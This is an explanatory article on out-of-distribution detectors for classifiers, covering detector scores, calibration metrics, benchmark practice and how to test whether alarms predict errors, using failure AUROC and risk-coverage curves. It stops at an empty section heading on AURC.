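# Testing whether out-of-distribution alarms predict errors and miscalibration

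## Detectors, confidence and calibration

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the branch of machine learning concerned with recognising inputs unlike a model's training data. A detector gives each input a detector score, which measures how unfamiliar the input looks, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Engineers add these alarms to models whose mistakes can do serious harm, such as those used in medical diagnosis or driving, on the assumption that a model is less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Anyone with a record of a model's right and wrong answers can test that assumption by checking whether wrong or overconfident answers are more common when the alarm is raised. The test draws on OOD detection and the study of calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right.

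### From input to confidence

Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers, models that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The layers of such a network turn the pixels into successively more abstract lists of numbers. The list that leaves the last layer but one (the penultimate layer) is the input's feature vector. From the features, the final layer computes one raw score per class, the logit. Logits can be any real numbers, so the softmax function converts them into positive numbers that sum to one. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ it gives class $k$ the probability

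$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}.$$

The class with the largest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence.

Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and toads produces the logits 4, 2 and 1. Softmax turns them into 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the answer is "cat" with confidence 0.84. Subtracting 3 from every logit gives 1, −1 and −2 but leaves the probabilities the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Doubling the original logits to 8, 4 and 2 keeps the answer "cat" but raises the confidence to 0.98. A network's confidence can therefore change a good deal without any of its answers changing.

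### Inputs from outside the training distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the model's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. An input can be OOD in three ways.

An out-of-distribution input may belong to a class the model was not trained on, which is called semantic shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fox shown to a classifier that knows only dogs and cats. Every answer the model can give is wrong, however good its features are.

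Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ differs from training, but the classes and the relation $P(Y \mid X)$ between an input and its correct label stay the same. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, where the training photographs showed dogs on grass. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In such cases one of the model's classes is still correct, and the model may well predict it.

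The input may also be an adversarial example, which an attacker has altered, often very slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. Many authors treat these attacks as a separate subject from out-of-distribution detection, but Lee, Lee and colleagues built one detector that handles both (*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, 2018).

Benchmark designers often use "OOD" more narrowly, to mean only inputs from new classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used test suite, uses the term this way, as does *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detection with an ensemble of classifiers. Both count an object from a known class as ID even in unfamiliar conditions, because the classifier should still recognise it. The wider sense is more useful for questions about reliability, since nightfall can reduce a model's accuracy without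 introducing any new classes.

Detectors that use only inputs cannot detect a change in the correct labels if the distribution of inputs stays the same, because the distribution of their scores stays the same too. This can happen when a hospital revises the criteria for a diagnosis.

### What detectors measure

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) sorts 21 current detectors by the information they use: the model's outputs, its penultimate features, both together, its intermediate layers, or its gradients (how the outputs would respond to small changes in the network or its input). Five detectors are enough to show the main ideas. Many papers give ID inputs the higher score, but the formulas below are signed so that a higher score always means a more unfamiliar input.

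The oldest of the five uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is just the model's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a simple standard for later methods to beat. Subtracting it from one gives the detector score:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x).$$

The score is high when the model divides its probability among several known classes. In the cat example it is 0.16.

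The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, also needs only the outputs, but it works on the logits before softmax:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k} e^{z_k(x)/T}.$$

$T$ is a constant called the temperature, here set to 1. The energy is high when all the logits are low, which means the network has found little evidence for any class. The energy is −4.17 for logits 4, 2 and 1, and −1.17 for logits 1, −1 and −2, but MSP is the same for both. Liu and colleagues compare two real pictures, one from the training distribution and one of a house number from outside it. The confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, and the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They expect energy to track familiarity because ordinary training lowers it on the training data. Logits can also carry a fixed bias towards certain classes regardless of the input, so *TriScore* (2026)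 subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

Feature-based detectors look one step earlier in the network. Lee and colleagues compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class in the training data and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that describes how features spread around those means. The score of a new input with features $h(x)$ is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

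$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales distance by how much the features normally vary. If two independent features have variances 4 and 0.25, an input 2 units from the mean along the first scores 1. An input 2 units from the mean along the second scores 16, because training inputs rarely lie that far out in that direction.

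This method treats the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud, and learned features need not have that shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, do without the assumption. They scale every feature vector to length one, measure the distance from the new input to each training input, sort the distances and take the $k$-th smallest:

$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert \tilde h(x) - \tilde h_{(k)} \rVert_2.$$

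Here $\tilde h$ is a rescaled feature vector and $\tilde h_{(k)}$ belongs to the $k$-th nearest training input. A high score means the input has few training inputs nearby. The choice of $k$ depends on the data, and is 50 for one dataset with ten classes and 200 for another with a hundred.

GRAM, the detector that Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, introduced, takes statistics from layers throughout the network. Each layer of an image network has many channels, and each channel records where in the picture some pattern occurs. A Gram matrix holds one number for every pair of channels, which is large when both patterns are strong in the same places. Sastry and Oore compute these numbers for the training images, along with variants that give more weight to the strongest activations, and note the smallest and largest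 value of each among the images that the network assigns to a given class. A new image then goes through the same calculation. Any value inside the range for its predicted class adds nothing. A value outside adds its relative overshoot, so that 6 against a previous maximum of 5 adds 0.2. With $\delta_l(x)$ as the sum of the overshoots in layer $l$, the score is

$$s_{\text{GRAM}}(x) = \sum_l \frac{\delta_l(x)}{\bar\delta_l},$$

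where $\bar\delta_l$ is the average of $\delta_l$ on held-out ID images and keeps the large layers from swamping the small ones. The score is high when activity inside the network looks unlike the activity that usually accompanies the answer it gave.

None of these formulas uses the correct label of the input being tested. The Mahalanobis score uses training labels to compute the class means, and GRAM uses the predicted class, whether or not it is correct. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that output-based scores measure uncertainty about which known label fits, while feature-based scores measure distance from the training features, and that neither is the same as whether an input comes from a different distribution. These scores also don't directly measure whether the prediction is wrong. A model can assign similar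 probabilities to "cat" and "dog" for a blurred cat and still correctly predict "cat", and an unusual toad's features can be far from those of every training image but still closest to those of the toads.

MSP is the score most directly related to correctness. If the model's confidence were calibrated, one minus that confidence would be the probability of error.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence can be taken that way. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 gets 80 of them right. Formally, with $\hat Y$ for the answer, $\hat P$ for the confidence and $Y$ for the correct label,

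$$\Pr(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Calibration depends on both the model and the population of inputs, because the probability that a prediction is correct is defined over that population. A model calibrated on ID inputs may be badly overconfident on the inputs that raise an alarm. It is always overconfident on inputs from new classes, because its accuracy on them is zero and any confidence above zero is too high.

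The usual summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through a case with nine predictions and five bins of equal width, two of which stay empty.

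| Confidence bin | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.545 | 0.045 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.688 | 0.063 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.867 | 0.200 |

Weighted by bin size, the differences add up to an ECE of 0.104. The calibration gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole group, is 0.716 − 0.667 = 0.049. It is smaller than the ECE because the model is underconfident in the middle bin and overconfident in the other two, and these differences partly cancel when their signs are kept. Unlike ECE, the gap shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall.

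A further weakness is that ECE depends on the number of bins. The same nine predictions give an ECE of about 0.18 with ten bins instead of five. More data makes the estimate steadier, but Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that binned estimates remain biased. ECE also ignores every predicted probability except the largest for each input.

The Brier score avoids bins. It takes the squared difference between the whole list of probabilities and the truth, with $y_k = 1$ for the correct class and 0 for the others:

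$$\text{Brier}(p, y) = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2.$$

The Brier score, averaged over inputs, ranges from 0 for certainty in the right class to 2 for certainty in a wrong one. Pavlovic's first prediction assigns probabilities of 0.78 to cat, 0.12 to dog and 0.10 to toad. The animal is a cat, so the prediction scores 0.07. The third prediction assigns 0.92 to toad when the animal is a dog, and scores 1.77.

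What makes this a good yardstick is that a forecaster gains nothing by shading the numbers. Take a single yes-or-no event that happens with probability $q$, and a forecast of $p$. The expected squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$ and nowhere else. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper. The right-hand side also shows its two ingredients. The first term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it vanishes under perfect calibration. The second is the uncertainty left over even when the stated probability is right. Averaged over all inputs, as Berta and colleagues set out, the two become calibration error and refinement error, and refinement error falls as the forecasts do a better job of telling the classes apart. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces the score to Brier in 1950 and a finer, three-part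 split to Murphy in 1973.

A classifier can be accurate without being well calibrated, and vice versa. In a test with ten equally common classes, one classifier might answer 90 of 100 images correctly, always with confidence 0.99 and the remaining 0.01 spread evenly over the other classes. It is accurate but overconfident, with an ECE of 0.09. A second classifier gives every class a probability of 0.1 whatever the image and always answers "cat". It is right 10% of the time, which matches its confidence, so its ECE is zero. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the first classifier ahead, at about 0.20 against 0.90. In a milder example from Pavlovic, seven in ten pictures show cats, and a model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 is perfectly calibrated even though its answer doesn't depend on the picture.

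### How benchmarks score a detector

The standard test of an OOD detector uses two or more datasets and does not record the classifier's mistakes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this method to Hendrycks and Gimpel, who took datasets that other researchers had collected for other purposes and treated one as in-distribution and another as out-of-distribution.

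Zhang and colleagues have standardised the procedure. In one of their benchmarks, the classifier learns from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which are small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, birds and trucks. The detector then scores 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the images of six other datasets. Two of these, the near-OOD group, also show distinct objects, but of other kinds. The other four, the far-OOD group, contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, which look entirely different. The designers removed more than two thousand images whose subjects overlapped with the ten known classes, and set aside some ID and OOD data for tuning the detectors.

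The main result is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD image gets a higher detector score than a randomly chosen ID image, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A second figure, FPR@95, measures performance at a single threshold, but papers define it differently. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) defines it as the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positives, so their figure is the share of ID inputs that raise an alarm when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs.

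A detector can get a perfect score on this test and still be of little use for catching errors. Suppose the classifier mislabels 450 of the 9,000 ID images. A detector that scores all 9,000 below every image of a house number earns an AUROC of 1, however it ranks the ID images among themselves, and its alarm may miss all 450 mistakes. An alarm on any of those mistakes would count as a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues also run a "full-spectrum" version that adds photographs taken under changed conditions to the ID side. In that version, an alarm on a blurry photograph of a dog counts against the detector even if the classifier labeled the dog a horse.

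Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished predicting whether a classifier will get an input wrong from predicting whether the input comes from another distribution. Benchmarks measure how well detectors do the second. Someone who has to act on a model's next answer faces the first problem. They need to know whether the answer is more likely to be wrong when the alarm sounds, and whether the model's confidence is then too high.

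## Deciding what the alarm should predict

Whether an alarm was right depends on whether it should predict unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers. The same detector with the same threshold can predict one well and the other badly, so evaluators have to choose between them before measuring anything.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, express the difference with two sets. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer to an input and $\Omega(x)$ the correct one, the model's scope is

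$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

Let $D_f$ be the set of inputs that the model classifies correctly, and let $D_{\text{ID}}$ be the set of inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Inputs outside $D_f$ are called out-of-model-scope. A perfect error detector raises an alarm on exactly the inputs outside $D_f$, and a perfect OOD detector on exactly the inputs outside $D_{\text{ID}}$. They disagree on OOD inputs that the model classifies correctly, where the OOD detector raises a needless alarm, and on ID inputs that the model gets wrong, where the OOD detector raises no alarm.

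An invented example shows how much this can matter. A model answers 10,000 inputs, getting 94% of the 9,000 familiar ones right and 70% of the 1,000 shifted ones. A perfect OOD detector raises an alarm on every shifted input and no others.

| Inputs | Number | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (no alarm) | 9,000 | 8,460 | 540 | 6% |
| Shifted (alarm) | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 30% |
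| All | 10,000 | 9,160 | 840 | 8.4% |

This detector misses most errors, but it is useful for choosing which answers to check. It flags only 300 of the 840 errors, or 36%, and 70% of the answers it flags are correct. But the other 30% are wrong, compared with 6% of the answers it doesn't flag. Someone with time to check 1,000 answers would find about 84 errors by picking at random and 300 by checking the flagged answers.

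A perfect error detector would do badly on an OOD benchmark for the same reason. It would raise 840 alarms, 540 of them on familiar inputs, and miss 700 of the 1,000 shifted inputs.

### A perfect OOD detector, judged on errors

Guérin and colleagues tried this with real networks. They used the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers) as in-distribution (ID) data and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the ID test images, and three contained adversarially attacked copies. Testing two network architectures on each pairing gave 54 scenarios. Because no real detector is perfect, they simulated a perfect one using the benchmark's own record of which images were OOD. They measured its recall, the share of the model's errors that it flagged, and its precision, the share of flagged images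 that the model got wrong.

New classes should be the easiest case, because every answer to them is wrong, so a detector that flags exactly the unfamiliar images predicts errors with a precision of 1. But the median recall over 18 scenarios was below 0.93. In at least half of the scenarios, this perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on familiar images. Recall was even lower for altered and attacked images, and precision also fell because the networks classified many of those images correctly.

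The figure of 0.93 depends on how many OOD images the test contains. One of the networks had an accuracy of 93.7% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, which would mean 630 errors in 10,000. With 10,000 images of new classes added, the perfect detector's recall is 10,000/10,630, or 0.94. With 1,000 added, it is 0.61, and with 100, it is 0.14. Where new classes are rare, most of a model's errors are on images of known classes, so the benchmark result overstates the share of errors that OOD detection would catch.

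The choice of target also changed which detector looked best. Guérin and colleagues compared six: Mahalanobis distance, MSP, energy, versions of the last two that first clip unusually large activations, and Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features and raises an alarm when an input falls outside them. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images, and the benefit of clipping was clearest for errors. For every detector except Outside-the-Box, they used the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Finding that threshold requires labels that nobody has in advance, so the comparison shows what the detectors can do at their best settings.

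Other papers chose the same target. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) proposes detecting the examples that the deployed model cannot predict correctly, whatever the cause. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of thresholds, defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, on both in-distribution and OOD inputs. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) make the most detailed criticism in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They point out that most papers on OOD detection say their purpose is to catch the classifier's failures, but then test against an "outlier label" that has nothing to do with the classifier.

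When Jaeger and colleagues tested how well detectors predict failures, none beat plain softmax confidence across the whole range of shifts. Methods from OOD research did better mainly when the new classes looked nothing like the training images. For a house-number classifier that also received CIFAR-10 photographs, the failure rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds, was 4.9% with Mahalanobis distance and 5.3% with softmax confidence. On wildlife photographs with a milder shift, in which the classes stayed the same but the images came from unfamiliar subgroups, the rate was 17.0% with Mahalanobis distance and 7.1% with confidence. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites further studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection generally did worse at detecting failures.

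### The case for detecting unfamiliarity

Judging an alarm by whether it predicts errors requires each input to have a right answer, and some inputs don't have one. Suppose a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays receives an X-ray of a knee. "No pneumonia" is arguably true, but nobody should rely on it. Guérin and colleagues avoid this problem for new classes by counting every answer to them as wrong. Their approach helps less with badly damaged images. They show a photograph of a dog at the strongest brightness setting and ask whether it is still a dog. If people can't tell, the original photograph's label is a doubtful standard for judging the model's answer.

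A workable definition of failure is any wrong answer, or any answer to an input outside the task. An alarm on an input outside the task, such as the knee, is then correct whatever the model answered. This definition requires someone to write down where the task ends, but whoever deploys the model needs to know that anyway.

A detector that ignores correctness may also be better at recognising novelty, which is a practical reason to use one. A later paper co-authored by Guérin, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), gives such detectors a separate role among three types of monitor. The first checks whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for. The second compares the input with the training data without using the model. The third looks for signs of error in the model's features or outputs.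 According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), European aviation guidance similarly distinguishes between monitoring the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation.

Dario and colleagues tried all three on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles. The second measured four simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and raised an alarm if any was extreme compared with the training images. The third drew boxes around the internal features of correct detections. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. Each monitor alone caught about a fifth of those errors, but the third rejected correct answers on only 6.6% of the images, against 15.9% for the first and 15.0%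 for the second. Together they caught nearly half the errors and rejected correct answers on 31.1% of the images.

The picture changed when the researchers corrupted the images. All the figures below are percentages of the test images.

| Corruption | Network wrong | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: correct answers rejected | Feature monitor: errors caught | Feature monitor: correct answers rejected |
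|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, mild | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Noise, severe | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Fog, mild | 24.2 | 8.9 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Fog, severe | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |

The feature monitor missed nearly all the errors that noise caused. Dario and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on the network, since whatever disturbs the network can also disturb the monitor. The input monitor caught all of these errors, but only by rejecting nearly every noisy image. That is sensible under severe noise, when the network is wrong on four images in five, but under mild noise the monitor also rejects the two images in three that the network gets right. Dario and colleagues accept such losses as a precaution when corruption is rare, but they conclude that none of these monitors yet keeps the system available enough for safety-critical use.

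So the two targets need different detectors, and a system may need both. But the reason to have a novelty detector is still that the model's answers are less reliable on novel inputs. The drop in reliability depends on the shift, and we can measure it only by counting failures.

### Do classifier scores measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues go further and object to the detectors themselves. They argue that training a classifier only on familiar classes doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else, so neither its outputs nor its features reliably indicate whether an input is OOD.

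Li and colleagues support this with several experiments. In one, they trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to separate dogs from cats, so their features almost entirely overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance told dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. In another, they selected photographs to which more than one label applied from ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand classes. These photographs are in-distribution, but networks are unsure about them, and output scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks can also be confident about OOD images. Across 14 networks, at thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images, output scores accepted on average more than 60% of the OOD images.

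Better formulas can recover only some of the missing information. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features with the labels "ID" and "OOD", which a real detector does not have. On difficult sets even this classifier could not fully separate the two, so no linear method could have recovered the missing information from those features. The largest network they tried, trained on internet-scale data, still fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC.

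If the aim is to catch errors, the ambiguous photographs are no longer a clear counterexample. An OOD detector is wrong to flag a picture that shows both a desk and a keyboard, but an error detector should pick up uncertainty about the label. An error detector also doesn't need to flag every covariate shift. If the features of a slightly blurred photo of a dog match those of a sharp one and the network labels it "dog", no alarm is needed. Li and colleagues observe that a good network should give the same answer under such changes, and that using its outputs to flag the change works against this. In one test, training a network to be uncertain on a set of outliers cut its accuracy under covariate shift by more than ten percentage points.

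Confident mistakes, such as calling a dog a cat with high confidence, are still failures by either standard. If the dog's features match those of real cats, no score computed from those features can tell them apart. The argument is therefore strong against using classifier-based scores to detect new classes, but much weaker against using them to detect ordinary errors.

Bomatter and Gouk (2026) provide a direct test in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*. Their classifier labels two-second recordings of the brain's electrical activity as normal or abnormal. They altered the test recordings in ways that happen in practice, such as changing the sampling rate or swapping electrodes, and compared two kinds of detector. Some detectors, including MSP, used the classifier. Others used a generative model, which learns what recordings look like without seeing any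 diagnoses. The best of these, Signal in the Noise, runs the generative model backwards to turn a recording into noise and checks whether that noise has the expected Gaussian distribution.

For the largest change in sampling rate, MSP, which measures the classifier's confidence, detected altered recordings with an AUROC of 0.383, worse than guessing, while Signal in the Noise's generative detector reached 0.989. Low confidence still went with low accuracy. Among unaltered recordings, confidence predicted errors well except at the very top of its range, while the generative detector's scores predicted them poorly outside the most extreme 1%. Bomatter and Gouk then let the classifier abstain based on either signal, using a pool that contained the original and altered versions of each recording.

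| Withhold the answer when | Share answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 67.5% |
| Confidence is low | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| The recording looks unfamiliar | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Either holds | 43.7% | 84.1% |

On the unaltered recordings alone, the pattern reversed. Withholding predictions when confidence was low raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8%, while withholding them when the input seemed unfamiliar raised it only to 80.8%. Each detector caught failures that the other missed, which supports Li and colleagues' account of what the scores measure. It also shows that a score can fail completely as an OOD detector and still help catch errors.

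The experiment made the generative detector look especially good because half the pool was altered and the classifier's accuracy on that half works out to only 54.5%, close to chance for two labels. Rejecting nearly all of that half therefore discarded only about 1.2 correct answers for each error it prevented. In the invented example, where the model gets 70% of the shifted inputs right, the same policy would discard about 2.3.

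A generative model does not guarantee good detection either. The obvious score is the probability density $p(x)$ that the model assigns to an input. Li and colleagues object that an input's chance of being OOD depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, not on $p(x)$ alone. When Bomatter and Gouk removed most of the high frequencies from the recordings, the density had an AUROC of 0.016, meaning that the altered recordings almost always had a higher density than the originals.

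### Building the labelled test set

To find out what an alarm predicts, the tester needs a record of where each input came from and whether the model's answer was a failure. The tester uses the failure label to judge whether the alarm was right, and the origin helps explain the alarm's mistakes.

The test set should start with familiar inputs, including the ones the model gets wrong. It needs many of them, because a model with 94% accuracy makes only 60 errors per thousand inputs. Their labels also need checking, because a wrong label can make a correct answer look like an error, and the detector is then penalized for not flagging it. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) draws on verified label errors in ImageNet's validation images, which OOD benchmarks usually treat as a clean reference.

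The next possible target is new classes, which must be absent from the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents, far below chance. The supposedly OOD class, memos, was in the training data, so the detector correctly scored memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the model, the AUROC was 0.911. The opposite mistake is to leave known classes in the OOD test set. Balachandran cites Bitterwolf and colleagues, who showed that common OOD test sets for ImageNet contain objects from its known classes, in some cases in more than half the images.

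A test should include changed conditions at several strengths. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. No point on that scale clearly marks where the images become OOD, but failure labels make it unnecessary to choose one. Using several strengths shows whether the alarm becomes more frequent as the model gets worse or, as with the noisy runway images, long before. Bomatter and Gouk altered copies of ordinary test recordings, so the correct labels carry over and any difference in accuracy between the originals and the copies comes from the change alone. Carried-over labels become less trustworthy as the alterations become more severe, so a person should check the most severe examples.

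If an attacker could plausibly reach the system, the test set should also include manipulated inputs. The tester should generate the attacks against the model under test and record which ones succeed, because an attacked image that the model still classifies correctly is not a failure.

The tester needs to set the proportions of these groups before anyone sees the results. In the invented example, raising the number of shifted inputs from 1,000 to 9,000 increases the errors on them from 300 to 2,700. The perfect OOD detector then catches 2,700 of 3,240 errors, and its recall rises from 36% to 83% although neither the detector nor the model has changed. The best mix is the one expected in use. If that is unknown, the tester can report each group separately and show how the overall result varies across a few plausible mixes.

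Jaeger and colleagues recommend leaving out errors on familiar inputs when testing a detector on new classes, because those errors would make the result harder to interpret. That is reasonable for comparing novelty detectors, but an evaluation of the whole system has to include them. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for metrics that score both kinds of failure jointly.

Tuning data must be separate from the test set. Tuning includes every choice made by looking at results, such as the feature layer, the number of neighbours or the threshold. A random split is often not enough. Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway on the same side of the split between training and validation because they were too similar to count as independent, and Bomatter and Gouk did the same with all recordings from one person. It's also wise to tune on some kinds of shift and test on others.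 Li and colleagues found that the feature directions that best exposed one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so a detector tuned and tested on fog may do well only on fog.

The choice of target affects how the detector should use the training data. Guérin and colleagues fitted Outside-the-Box once on all training images and once on only those that the network classified correctly, reasoning that misclassified images are not examples of safe behaviour. Using only the correctly classified images raised recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small, but it requires no new labels.

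Finally, detectors have to be compared on the same fixed model. Jaeger and colleagues note that a method which alters the classifier also alters the set of failures, and could score well by adding mistakes that are easy to detect. If the model is retrained, the tester can keep the inputs and their correct labels, but has to run the new model, mark its failures again and recompute the detector scores. The scores need recomputing because the way a classifier was trained affects how well detectors work on it, as Krumpl and colleagues document.

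## Measuring whether the score ranks errors

Once every test input has a detector score and a failure label, the tester can check whether failures tend to score higher than correct answers. This check comes before choosing a threshold, because a score unrelated to failure cannot give a useful alarm at any threshold.

### Failure AUROC

Failure AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher detector score than a randomly chosen correct answer. To compute it, the tester pairs every failure with every correct answer, counts one point for each pair in which the failure scores higher and half a point for each tie, and divides the total by the number of pairs. OOD benchmarks compute AUROC the same way, but with the labels "OOD" and "ID" instead of "failure" and "correct".

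The invented example from the previous section shows how much the change of labels matters. The perfect OOD detector gives every shifted input the same high score and every familiar input the same low score, so its OOD AUROC is 1. But only 300 of the model's 840 errors were on shifted inputs, as were 700 of its 9,160 correct answers. For a score with only two values, the failure AUROC is

$$\tfrac12\left(1 + \frac{300}{840} - \frac{700}{9160}\right) = \tfrac12\,(1 + 0.357 - 0.076) = 0.64.$$

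Counting pairs of one error and one correct answer gives the same result. In 33% of the pairs, the error is on a shifted input and the correct answer is on a familiar one, so the error scores higher. In 5%, the reverse is true. In the remaining 62%, both inputs come from the same group and tie. Each tie counts as half, so these pairs add 31 points to the 33, for a total of 64%.

A real detector would also rank the inputs within each group. The failure AUROC would be 0.95 if it ranked every error above every correct answer within both groups, and 0.33 if it did the opposite. The OOD AUROC would be 1 in both cases.

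Ties can also arise by accident, through rounding. Jaeger and colleagues tested a vision transformer, a type of network that tends to produce very high confidence, and found that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounded its softmax confidence to exactly 1 for about 82% of CIFAR-10 test images. These ties lowered the failure AUROC of confidence from 94.9% to 85.9%. With 16-bit numbers, it fell to 69.3%. They recommend computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic or dividing the logits by a temperature first. Because this rounding error can make an OOD score appear better than confidence, it should be ruled out before accepting such a result.

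The same transformer was wrong on only 1.2% of the images, so the failure AUROC estimate is noisy. The bootstrap is the usual way to measure this noise. The tester draws many new test sets of the same size from the original one, with replacement, and sees how much the failure AUROC varies between them. To compare two scores, the tester computes the failure AUROC of both on each resampled set and looks at the difference.

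### The risk-coverage curve

Failure AUROC does not measure how many failures there are. That is harmless when every score is tested on the same classifier, but some methods change the classifier. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of ConfidNet, which trains an addition to the network to estimate confidence. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it had a higher failure AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the softmax outputs of many runs with random parts of the network switched off. But training with dropout had made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout system let fewer errors through overall.

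A risk-coverage curve reflects both the model's accuracy and how well the detector score ranks its failures. The tester sorts the answers from the lowest detector score to the highest and accepts the first $k$ of $n$. Coverage is $k/n$, and selective risk is the share of those $k$ answers that are failures. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every $k$ gives the curve.

In the invented example, with ties broken at random, the perfect OOD detector has an expected selective risk of 6% at any coverage up to 90%, because it accepts only familiar inputs. Above 90% coverage it also accepts shifted inputs, and the risk rises to 7.3% at 95% coverage and 8.4% at full coverage. A random score would give an expected risk of 8.4% at every coverage. A perfect error detector would keep the risk at zero up to 91.6% coverage, which is the model's accuracy.

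The area under the curve, AURC, is the mean selective risk over all coverage levels:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac1n \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac1k \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_{(i)},$$

where $r_{(i)}$ is 1 if the $i$-th answer in the sorted list is a failure and 0 if it is correct. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) interprets it as the selective risk to expect when someone picks the coverage at random. In the invented example it is 0.061 for the perfect OOD detector, 0.084 for a random score and 0.004 for the perfect error detector.

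### The flaw in AURC

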